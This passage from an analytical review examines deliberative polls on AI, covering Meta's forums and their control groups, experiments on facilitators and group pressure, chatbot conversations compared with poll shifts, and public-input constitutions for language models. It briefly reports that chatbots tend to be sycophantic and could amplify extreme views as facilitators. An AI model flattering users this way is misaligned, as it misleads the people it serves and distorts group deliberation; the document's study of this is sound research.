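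Regression to the mean is also unlikely to fully explain the German gaps. There were 13, and chance would produce about two, so the people who turned up probably did hold somewhat different opinions from the controls. Lasting differences do not fade when the same people answer again. During the study, eight of the 13 gaps shrank, four grew and one stayed the same, a pattern that a mixture of momentary and lasting differences would produce.

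A common remedy is to compare participants with controls who gave the same initial answer. This works well when the groups differ only by chance. When they differ in lasting ways, it can also mislead, because people may give the same first answer but their later answers may still move back towards different averages. An effect deserves more trust if it appears under both methods than if it appears under only one.

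Germany's other three significant shifts don't have this problem, since the groups began close together. Participants became more favourable to predictable answers from chatbots meant for information (+0.709), to chatbots that respond to emotional cues if the user knows (+0.618), and to drawing on local organisations that respect human rights (+0.638). The Brazilian result on past conversations doesn't have it either, because participants started below the controls and moved further away, whereas regression would have brought the groups together. The American shift on bot disclosure is weaker evidence, because it closed about half of an initial gap.

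### Did the forums make people warmer towards AI?

After every Meta forum on AI, more participants thought the technology had a positive impact on their lives. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab combined three questions, about everyday life, work and personal life, into one measure for ten national samples.

| Forum | Country | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
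| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

All ten figures in the table rose, which is unlikely to be sampling error, but the table has no control group. That matters because opinion about AI evidently shifts a good deal without deliberation, though mostly over longer periods than the one between a forum's two surveys. In the two American samples, the share with a positive view before deliberating was almost 12 points lower in 2025 than in 2023, a bigger change than either forum produced.

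In 2023, the share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 12.3 percentage points in Brazil, 11.8 in the United States, 9.4 in Spain and 7.3 in Germany. Chang and colleagues attribute these increases to the deliberations. But the share of people who have ever used a product cannot fall if they answer accurately, and chatbots were still new in late 2023. Controls who had just answered dozens of questions about chatbots may also have tried one out of curiosity.

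Participants became more critical of AI on some questions and more favorable on others. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57.3% to 69.0% among Americans and from 52.6% to 63.9% among Spaniards. Over the same weekend, the share of Spaniards who thought chatbots would make people less lonely rose from 43.6% to 54.2%. Brazilians became less worried about fake news (40.8% before, 32.4% after), while the views of Germans and Americans on it hardly changed.

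### Later deliberative polls on AI

Stanford's lab has since taken part in at least four more rounds of deliberative polling on AI. Most had control groups, but those groups' answers are much harder to find.

| Date and subject | Participants | Controls | Control-group results |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, chatbots (Meta) | 1,545 in four countries | 1,108 | Averages before and after, for each proposal |
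| October 2024, AI agents (Meta) | 887 in five countries | 1,033 | None in the Stanford and Meta summaries |
| October 2025, Colorado's AI law | 202 nationwide, 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 | None in the lab's summary |
| November 2025, AI agents (six companies) | 503 in two countries | None mentioned | None in the Stanford and Meta summaries |
| November 2025, AI wearables (Meta) | 319 in the United States, 261 in India | Yes | Answers before the forum only |

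The 2024 forum covered 19 proposals about AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) gives the size of the control group. Stanford CDDRL reports that participants and controls had similar demographics and attitudes to AI. This would make a difference-in-differences estimate more trustworthy than the one for Germany in 2023.

Participants preferred to choose actively what an agent remembers about them, rather than have memory on by default or be asked only once. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* found that approval there rose most, by 17.9 points, for letting users select and update their data settings. Support for autonomous agents fell when the agents did not disclose what they were doing. These results, from five new countries, resemble the 2023 results on stored conversations. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* emphasizes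 support for agents that remember earlier conversations, provided there are transparency and user controls.

Outside researchers may be able to make the missing comparison with people who did not deliberate. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* announced that Meta would support independent researchers in evaluating the forum data and publishing papers on it.

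Two polls dealt with software that makes or informs decisions about people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the one on Colorado's law, which regulates predictive algorithms in areas such as employment, housing and health care. That poll compared only 52 participants with 67 controls. In the American part of the 2023 forum, shifts of about half a point were just large enough to be statistically significant. If answers varied as much in the Colorado poll, it could detect only shifts of more than a point, and just two of the 144 effects in 2023 were that large.

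*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, by Arnesen, Broderstad, Fishkin and colleagues, describes the other poll, in Norway. Participants discussed using AI to help decide where refugees settle, to support a welfare-to-work programme and to inform parole decisions. Afterwards, they knew more about these uses and supported AI more overall. The study had a control group and surveyed people before and after, so it is better evidence of growing support than the before-and-after figures from Meta's forums. The lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* also lists a deliberative poll in Taiwan on using AI to improve information integrity.

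The industry-wide forum on agents produced mostly qualitative findings. Participants in both countries preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture. According to Meta, they wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of inferring it from location or language. Neither Meta nor Stanford FSI gives percentages in its summary, so the summaries don't show how far opinions moved.

The wearables forum had some of the largest changes of any forum on AI. Among Americans, average support for letting workplaces and schools decide how people use AI glasses on their premises rose by 1.297 points, more than any change among participants in 2023. Support for no rules on using them in public fell by 1.044 points. The share opposed to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%.

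This forum's control group also answered both surveys, but the lab's American report compares it with the participants only on the survey before the event. In 2023, the control group's largest change on any proposal was 0.58 points, which gives a rough idea of how far opinion can move without deliberation. By that standard, some of the 1.297-point rise probably comes from the forum. American support for having no rules in public, in a future where AI glasses are common, fell by 0.6 points, and most of that fall could have happened anyway.

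For that same future, the lab asked who should decide how people may use the glasses in public. The American and Indian figures show the share in favour of each answer. The Indian figures are from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

| Who should decide | United States before | United States after | India before | India after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 56.0% | 66.3% | 66.8% | 67.2% |
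| Governments | 31.8% | 37.0% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| Companies | 15.0% | 20.4% | 50.6% | 50.5% |
| The AI assistant | 14.6% | 19.7% | 45.6% | 48.8% |
| Nobody (no rules) | 31.6% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 32.2% |

Deliberation moved these figures by at most 12 points, and the two countries remained 35 points apart on governments. Part of that gap may reflect a habit of agreeing with survey statements, since about half or more of the Indian participants supported each of four decision-makers. This habit has less effect on the order of preference, which also differed between the countries. After deliberating, Americans put individuals first and Indians put governments first.

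The same tendency to agree makes a more worrying result harder to interpret. Among Indian participants, 50.9% agreed that the discussion software "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions", compared with 20% of Americans. More than 90% of the Indians also agreed that the software gave everyone a chance to take part. Even allowing for a tendency to agree, the American figure means that one participant in five suspected the software of taking sides.

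Stanford FSI has announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. If the organisers recruit a control group and publish its answers from before and after the forum, readers will be able to tell how much of any change in views about AI agents would have happened anyway.

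## Whether learning, argument or group pressure produces the change

Meta's control groups give good reason to think that the 2023 forum changed some opinions about chatbots, but they can't show which part of the forum changed them. Supporters' case for deliberation depends on most of the change having come from information and argument. Sceptics suspect that it came from the influence of the facilitator or of the majority in each small group. Most of the experiments that separate these influences are about subjects other than AI.

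### Reading at home and talking at the event

People start to deliberate before a deliberative poll begins. The organisers send out the briefing in advance, and participants discuss it with family and colleagues, who often share their views. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to measure what the event itself adds. In March 2002, the researchers brought together 133 people from the New Haven area of Connecticut to discuss whether the local airport should offer more flights and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Participants received materials on both questions. The researchers randomly assigned half of the sixteen small groups to discuss the airport first and the other half to start with tax sharing. They surveyed everyone beforehand, halfway through and at the end.

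All the groups had the same chance to read and talk about both questions at home, but by the halfway point of the event each had discussed only one there. The table shows how far average opinion moved, on scales from −1 to 1.

| Direction of change, and what the group discussed first | First survey to halfway | Halfway to end |
|---|---|---|
| Towards non-compulsory tax sharing (tax first) | +0.313 | +0.090 |
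| Towards non-compulsory tax sharing (airport first) | −0.012 | +0.318 |
| Against airport expansion (airport first) | +0.168 | −0.004 |
| Against airport expansion (tax first) | +0.085 | −0.033 |

Opinion on tax sharing hardly changed until a group discussed the question, and then it changed a lot. On the airport, both halves of the participants had changed their views somewhat by the halfway point, and neither changed much afterwards. The gap between the halves at that point was well within sampling error. Most of this smaller change probably came from reading and conversation at home.

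Farrar and colleagues think familiarity explains the difference. In the year before the event, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport and mentioned tax sharing seven times. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two issues can't establish it. If it is right, discussion should have most effect on questions people have seldom heard debated, such as whether an AI agent may complete a purchase without asking.

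Learning followed the same timetable. Among people who discussed tax sharing first, the share of correct answers to two factual questions about it rose from 23.5% to 64.0% by the halfway point. Among the others, it rose from 27.3% to 33.6%. Each session combined small-group discussion with a panel of experts, so the experiment shows that the sessions mattered, but not whether participants were responding to the facts, the arguments or each other.

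The sessions also made people's preferences easier to combine. As an example of preferences that are hard to combine, suppose a third of a forum's participants rank constant reminders that a chatbot is a bot first, periodic reminders second and a single notice third. Another third rank periodic reminders first, a single notice second and constant reminders third. The rest rank a single notice first, constant reminders second and periodic reminders third. Constant reminders then beat periodic ones, periodic ones beat a single notice, and a single notice beats constant reminders, each by two to one. Whichever option the developer chooses, two thirds of the participants would prefer the same alternative.

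Such a cycle can't arise if the options lie on a shared scale, such as frequency, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Farrar and colleagues calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single scale. On tax sharing, that share rose from 52% to 80%, and in each half of the sample most of the rise came in the period when the groups first discussed the question. Such a rise is useful to a developer whichever way opinion moves. But the researchers note that participants may just adopt the ordering that political elites use, and a briefing can supply that without anyone thinking the matter through.

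### Changing one's mind without learning anything

An experiment in Geneva left out the briefing and the experts. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) had 122 students discuss for 75 minutes whether foreigners who had lived in the canton for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. Foreigners made up 44% of the students. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three formats, with four groups in each. The formats differed only in what the facilitator asked people to do.

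| Instruction | Change in average support (0 to 10) | Average size of individual changes | Gain on knowledge index | Influence of the other members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a position at the start and justify it | +0.02 | 1.03 | +0.071 | 0.17 |
| Discuss values and facts first, take a position after 40 minutes | +0.07 | 1.20 | +0.080 | 0.49 |
| Introduce yourself without taking a position | −1.37 | 1.83 | +0.024 | 1.14 |

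Opinions changed most in the format where students learned least. The small gain in knowledge there was not statistically significant, while the gains in the other two formats were. It was also the only format in which the starting views of the other members had a significant influence on where a student ended up. Baccaro and colleagues estimate the effect as

predicted change = 1.141 × (median support among the others at the start) − 8.826

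The formula predicts a fall of 2.0 points for a student whose fellow members began with a median of 6, and a rise of 1.4 points for one whose fellow members began with a median of 9. Because students were randomly assigned to groups, chance determined which way many of them moved.

Persuasion is unlikely to explain this pattern, although a group with more supporters will usually come up with more arguments on their side. The researchers coded 1,361 contributions. In the groups where nobody had to take a position, only 2% of contributions were explicit arguments for extending the vote and 1% were arguments against. Where students had to state a position, the figures were 13% and 2%. Baccaro and colleagues suspect pressure to conform, but that can't be the whole explanation, since students in a group with a median of 6 would on average have ended up well below it. The exact formula deserves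 little weight because there were only four groups per format, but the contrast between the formats is striking.

Stable opinions don't prove good reasoning either. As the researchers expected, students may have been reluctant to back down in front of the others once they had announced and defended a position. But the experiment does refute the assumption that a large shift in opinion is a sign of successful deliberation.

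Research on full deliberative polls has not settled how much learning contributes to changes in opinion. Baccaro and colleagues cite Luskin and others, who found that gains in knowledge were an important driver of these changes. They also cite David Sanders, who studied a Europe-wide deliberative poll and found no factor that reliably predicted who would change their mind.

### A facilitator with an opinion

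A few sentences from a facilitator can shift a vote. In 2007 the 107 students on a Yale politics course discussed and voted on their coursework and exams. They knew the result would bind the whole class, but not that they were taking part in an experiment. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) randomly gave the facilitators of 24 small groups either neutral or partisan scripts. Partisan facilitators read out three statements in favour of one option, at the start, middle and end, and could otherwise only nod or shake their heads.

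For coursework, students chose between writing three short papers and writing one short paper and one long one. In groups with a neutral facilitator, 17% voted for the option with the long paper. Support was about 20 percentage points higher when the facilitator recommended it. On exams, 93.9% of students with a neutral facilitator voted for a midterm and a final over a single cumulative exam. That share was about 20 points lower when the facilitator recommended the cumulative exam. Facilitators who recommended the already popular option had less effect, partly because they had few students left to persuade.

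The facilitators were graduate students, whom undergraduates may have regarded as experts. Each script combined a recommendation with an argument, so the experiment cannot separate deference from persuasion. The facilitators felt that the script left them little influence, and a skilful partisan who could speak freely might have more. Spada and Vreeland cite a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where civil society leaders and public officials ran the meetings and differences between facilitators accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes.

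Facilitators in deliberative polls are supposed to keep their opinions to themselves, and this seems to help. Spada and Vreeland report that another study by Farrar's team compared active facilitators with passive ones, none of whom expressed a view, and found no robust differences in participants' opinions. Even neutral rules may affect the result. In some of the Yale groups, nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance. Support for the less popular coursework option was 17 points higher in those groups, although the rule made no clear difference to the vote on exams. The software in Meta's forum also allotted turns, so it may have affected opinion even if it favoured no proposal.

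### Like-minded groups and mixed ones

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied the kind of group that Sunstein warns about in his theory of group polarization. They recruited 63 people in Colorado and had liberals from Boulder talk to other liberals, and conservatives from Colorado Springs talk to other conservatives, about global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, the cause is unlikely to be something that affected everyone, such as national news or answering the same questions twice. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, also report that opinions within each camp became more alike and that even anonymous answers became more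 extreme.

Small groups in deliberative polls do not usually behave like this. Luskin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls and treated each small group's opinion on each issue as one case, which gave them 2,601 cases. With opinions scored from 0 to 1, they calculate

polarization = (group average after − group average before) × side

where "side" is 1 if the group started above the midpoint and −1 if it started below. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 scores +0.1. A group that moves from 0.4 to 0.5 scores −0.1, because it has become more moderate. The researchers also measured whether members' opinions became more alike, and whether groups moved towards the initial views of their men, their better-educated members or their richer ones.

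If social pressure governed the discussions, all of these measures should be clearly positive on average. Luskin and colleagues found no strong or routine effect. Opinions became slightly more alike, and groups moved slightly towards the midpoint and slightly away from the views of their more advantaged members. This is good evidence against the fear that educated and confident participants regularly win others over. It doesn't address Lynn Sanders's complaint that listeners take some people less seriously, because a group can ignore its poorest member without moving towards the views of its richest.

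Regression to the mean lowers the polarization score, which could hide a small amount of real polarization. Small average shifts are also a weak test of the researchers' theory that weighing arguments undoes the effects of everyday life on people's opinions. Under that theory, deliberation makes groups more moderate if one-sided news had pushed them towards an extreme, and more extreme if inattention had kept them near the middle. Only a strong and consistent shift would count against the theory, and the 21 polls did not show one.

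Colorado and the deliberative polls differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't identify the cause. The Colorado participants became more extreme even in their anonymous answers, although private answers are often said to protect people from group pressure. They had first tried to agree on a group position, which nobody has to do in a deliberative poll. That difference probably isn't decisive, judging by a Finnish experiment on nuclear power that Baccaro and colleagues describe. Some groups had to write a common statement and others voted by secret ballot, but the researchers found no systematic difference in how far opinions changed.

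The mixed groups and balanced materials of a deliberative poll are more likely explanations. Both supply arguments that a group of only liberals or only conservatives would not think of, and a facilitator can make sure participants consider them. The Colorado groups had no balanced briefing and no trained facilitator.

Even without that help, like-minded people do not always drive one another to extremes. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe had groups decide how to divide money, and varied whether their members were like-minded. Discussion made the choices more moderate. *Deliberation and Polarization* describes a version of the experiment in which 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, and the groups moved towards a fair split. This may be the rhetorical asymmetry that Sunstein found in juries, since an even division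 is easier to argue for. Questions about civil unions have no such obvious compromise. Among questions about AI, how often a chatbot should identify itself is more like the division of money than questions about chatbot romance are.

### What is left a year later

A developer who bases a long-term rule on participants' views has reason to check whether those views last. The most detailed evidence comes from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll in which 523 registered voters from across the United States met for a weekend. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching resource, reports that participants moderated their political attitudes in the short run but eventually returned to their old views. It also reports that they were more likely to take part in civic life in the long run.

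Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants and a control group again about a year after the event. The two groups differed in how they intended to vote and in how they did vote, which the researchers attribute to a lasting increase in political engagement. This does not prove that participants kept the policy views they reached that weekend. The forum may lead someone to follow politics more closely and, as a result, drift back to their party's position.

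Hostility between the parties may follow yet another pattern. Enríquez and colleagues cite work by Fishkin's team as evidence that deliberation reduces this hostility and that the reduction lasts. Someone can return to their old opinion on taxes and still think better of people who disagree with them.

The return to old views does not show that group pressure produced the new ones. People would revert if they had gone along with the group and then left it, but also if good arguments had persuaded them and they later forgot those arguments or heard only one side for a year. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants what they remember. If those who can still state the arguments on both sides have kept their new views and the others have not, forgetting is the better explanation. Participants may also have a good reason to change their views on AI, because the products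 change within a year and an agent may no longer make the mistakes the briefing described.

### Talking to a chatbot instead of a group

If arguments and information cause the shifts in deliberative polls, similar shifts should appear when people encounter arguments without a group. Hewitt and colleagues' chatbot benchmark offers a test of this, although they designed it for another purpose. They randomly assigned each of their 4,088 participants to one of twelve topics, which together covered 65 proposals. Six topics came from Meta's 2023 forum and six from the three America in One Room polls, on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and elections.

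Participants rated the proposals on their topic, exchanged two to ten messages with a chatbot, and rated the proposals again. The chatbot was one of six models released in 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants asked the models to act as a discussion partner, and nobody told the models to persuade anyone. Conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average. A quarter of the participants, the control group, talked about travel instead.

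| | US politics | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who said the policy conversation changed their views | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Average size of individual changes (0 to 10) | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| Association with the polls' shifts, after talking about policy | p = 0.02 | p = 0.01 |
| Association with the polls' shifts, after talking about travel | p = 0.46 | p = 0.26 |
| Change in the spread of opinion after talking about policy | +0.11 | +0.10 |

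The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if none existed. It was low, so average opinion probably did tend to move in the same direction after conversations about policy as it had in the polls. A low p-value doesn't mean the association was strong.

The lack of a significant association among the controls is weaker evidence than it looks. On average, about 255 people discussed each topic with a chatbot, but only about 85 controls answered the same questions. The controls' averages were therefore about 1.7 times as noisy, which would have made an association of the same size harder to detect. Comparing the two associations directly would be more informative than noting that only one is significant.

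The American results from Meta's forum are also noisy, and few were statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this kind of noise tends to hide an association, so the true link between the chatbots' influence and that of the polls may be stronger than they estimated.

A person alone with a chatbot has no majority, confident neighbour or human facilitator to sway them, so group pressure can't explain any effect the conversations share with the polls. This is some of the better evidence that information and argument account for part of the polls' shifts.

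The same comparison also suggests that Democrats and Republicans move closer together when they talk with other people but not when they talk with a chatbot. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (p = 0.02). After the chatbot conversations it was practically unchanged (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because chatbots are sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but their analysis does not test this. Supporters of deliberation can attribute the narrowing in the polls to participants hearing each other's reasons, while sceptics can attribute it to politeness. The slight tendency of small groups to become more alike in Luskin's 21 polls fits either explanation.

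### Shared reasons or a shared slant

Agreement between a chatbot and a deliberative poll's briefing is good evidence that both are accurate only if they don't share the same bias. They draw on much of the same published material, some of it written by the experts who speak at forums. If most of what experts and journalists publish on climate policy leans one way, a chatbot and a briefing can both move people in that direction while appearing balanced.

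The six models had much the same effect on opinion, although participants rated the conversations quite differently and scored GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities. This similarity doesn't help to decide the matter. Perhaps any competent model finds the same good arguments, but Hewitt and colleagues cite research showing that different language models' political biases are highly correlated, which would produce the same pattern.

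One way to find out would be to instruct a chatbot to make the best honest case against the view that gained support in a poll. If people moved just as readily the other way, the original agreement would have depended more on which arguments they heard than on how strong those arguments were. Models can be more persuasive than they were in the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, who describe the shifts they found as modest compared with those in earlier research, where models were told to persuade.

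The benchmark takes the polls' shifts as its standard, so it cannot show that deliberation improves people's views. Someone who thinks Meta's briefing was slanted could accept all the study's numbers and conclude that chatbots have the same slant. The researchers also left out immigration and other issues on which the relevant facts had changed since the polls, so the association may not hold for some of the subjects on which people most fear a chatbot's influence.

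### Software as facilitator

The automated platform that Stanford used for Meta's forum only runs the meeting. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues compared this kind of software with human facilitators. Their 671 participants discussed citizens' proposals on drug policy and fuel prices in one of three settings: face to face with a human facilitator, online with a human facilitator, or online with an automated one. All received the same kind of briefing and could question experts.

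In all three settings, participants learned, their opinions moved in the same direction, and they drew closer together. Lindell and colleagues found slight differences in the amount of change but concluded that, overall, the setting did not affect the outcome. This is reassuring for organisers who want to save money by replacing people with software. It also suggests that a human facilitator's warmth or authority was not the main cause of the changes in these discussions.

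The result does not show that the software was neutral, because an automated facilitator and a human one can carry the same bias if they take groups through the same agenda in the same order. It also does not cover software that does more than run the meeting. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues explore whether automated deliberation could reach people well beyond a minipublic and make them more deliberative voters. At that scale, even a small bias in the software would matter because it would affect every group at once.

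A system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, takes a much larger part in the discussion. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works in rounds:

1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
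3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system selects the one with the broadest predicted support.
4. Members criticise the statement, and the language model revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. They often changed their views afterwards and converged on a shared position. The researchers found that successful statements incorporated dissenting opinions while respecting the majority position.

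Convergence means something different here than in a deliberative poll, because the system is built to produce agreement by searching for wording that people will endorse, whereas the organisers of a deliberative poll don't ask for agreement. Members never answer one another directly, and no experts correct their facts. Someone may move towards the statement because it contains a reason they had overlooked, or because they learn from it what the group thinks, which can shift opinion even without discussion. Researchers could separate these two effects by showing the same statement to different people, describing it to some as the group's view and to others as one person's opinion.

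Facilitators built on language models also have weaknesses that a timer and a list of prompts do not. Enríquez and colleagues warn that sycophantic models can amplify extreme views instead of moderating them. A facilitator that praised each speaker's point could make a group that already leaned one way more confident in its original position, even if the facilitator never stated an opinion.

The Yale experiment is a model for testing this. Organisers could randomly give some groups software with neutral prompts and others software that summarises one side's arguments a little more warmly, and compare the groups' final answers. They would need to tell participants about the test afterwards and leave the altered groups out of the published results. The comparison would show how much influence such software could have, which the organisers of the wearables forum could not learn by asking participants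 whether they suspected the software of taking sides.

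## What public input has done to AI systems so far

Researchers have shown that written rules from the public can change how a language model behaves. They have not shown that deliberation improves the rules or the model, because participants in the main experiments gave their views without discussing them.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The best-known experiment is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company that matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region. They turned away people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

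Anthropic reports that participants saw the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, where they had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then turned the results into a constitution.

1. They removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. One casualty was "The AI should report illegal activity", since the model had no means of reporting anything.
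2. They ranked the rest by Polis's measure of agreement across opinion groups, of which the software found two.
3. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-ranked public statements until they had 95 ideas too. The lowest score that made the cut was 0.723.
4. They merged statements that said much the same thing.
5. They reworded each statement as an instruction for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

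Polis multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement, so a statement that both support equally needs 85% agreement in each to reach the 0.723 cutoff. A statement with 80% support in both groups scores 0.64 and is excluded. This cutoff removes most of the questions on which people disagree, which are the ones deliberation is meant for.

Huang and colleagues found little polarization even before the cut. On the median statement, the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was 75 percentage points. They take this as a sign of common ground, but few people would vote against a statement that a chatbot should be respectful. They accept that people may agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it.

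The organisers made many decisions along the way, most of which Huang and colleagues discuss openly.

| Decision | What the organisers chose | What another choice could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | American adults with some familiarity with generative AI | Brought in other countries' values, or the worries of people new to AI |
| Which examples to start with | 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution | Suggested other topics to the first voters |
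| What to remove | Demands that a constitution alone could not meet, among others | Passed those demands on to the company's product teams |
| How to rank statements | By agreement across both groups | Kept popular statements that one group disliked |
| How much to keep | As many ideas as Anthropic's constitution contained | Produced a shorter or longer constitution |
| How to treat repetition | Each idea counts once | Given more weight to ideas that many people submitted |
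| How to settle conflicts between principles | Leave them to the model | Asked participants which principle should win |
| What to train on | The same harmful prompts for both models | Used prompts closer to the public's concerns |

Some of these decisions probably mattered little, such as the choice of the 21 starting statements, which were soon a small minority of those in circulation. The importance of others depends on the technology of the time. Leaving out the statement about illegal activity was a technical decision for a chatbot that could only produce text. An AI agent with access to email can report a crime, so an organiser who removed the same statement today would be deciding a moral question for the public.

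### What the public's constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the one Anthropic had published for Claude. They kept everything else the same, including the other training data and the random seed. By their count, about half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version had more about impartiality and about accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

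| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The two models were equally capable. The ratings are Elo scores, which the researchers calculated from people's choices between different models' responses. The gap in helpfulness is not statistically significant. The 22-point gap in harmlessness is barely significant, and on the usual Elo scale it means that people would choose the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. It is also unclear which model did better on this measure, because the score is labelled "harmlessness" in the article's text but "harmfulness" in its results table.

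The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ benchmark measures how much a model relies on stereotypes when a question cannot be answered from the information given, such as which of two people is bad with computers when the text mentions only their ages. The model with the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which Huang and colleagues connect to the principles on accessibility. However, all nine results come from the same pair of models, so they are not independent confirmations.

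This result is evidence that the content of the public's constitution was useful, but only indirect evidence for the value of consulting the public. Training depends on a constitution's text, not on who wrote it, so Anthropic's staff would have got the same model if they had written the same sentences. It was also the researchers, not the participants, who chose low bias as a sign of a good model. The result suggests that members of the public came up with useful material that the staff had left out.

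Although one model was trained on the public's principles, its answers to questions from American opinion surveys were two to three percentage points less representative than the other model's. This was true for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, it was doing what participants wanted when they voted for impartiality. A developer therefore can't tell whether a model follows the public's wishes by checking whether it shares the public's opinions.

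The models' answers to individual prompts also differed in ways that fit their constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. However, the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

These differences are not evidence for or against deliberation, because participants did not discuss the rules or vote on them a second time. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion between participants "could also yield a more reflective public voice".

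### OpenAI's survey of individual judgments

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on general rules without seeing how a model would apply them. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, participants did not see the rules. Each ranked specific responses to between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices.

To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

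The 80% figure measures how often the model, using the Spec, agreed with participants, not how much of the Spec people accept. If it refers to pairs of responses, guessing would produce 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already trained on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. To test this, the same model could rank the responses without seeing the Spec. If it still agreed with participants about 80% of the time, the figure would mainly reflect the model's training.

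OpenAI looked for possible amendments to the Spec in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the participants' judgments and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked these against the participants' written reasons. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed.

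OpenAI rejected some proposals during internal review, either on principle or because of practical obstacles. The Spec ranks its rules by authority, and the company was less willing to change those near the top. Its reviewers also weighed risks that participants had little reason to think about when ranking four responses, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation.

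In effect, only OpenAI's staff deliberated. If participants had heard about the risk of mass manipulation, some might have stopped supporting a permissive rule, and others might have wanted it anyway. When OpenAI declines a change for this kind of reason, it can't know whether people would still want the change after hearing the objection.

### Recording people's reasons

The survey also produced a public dataset of people's reasons, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). After ranking the responses to a prompt, each participant saw six criteria that a response might meet and rated them from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this). They could also write and rate criteria of their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

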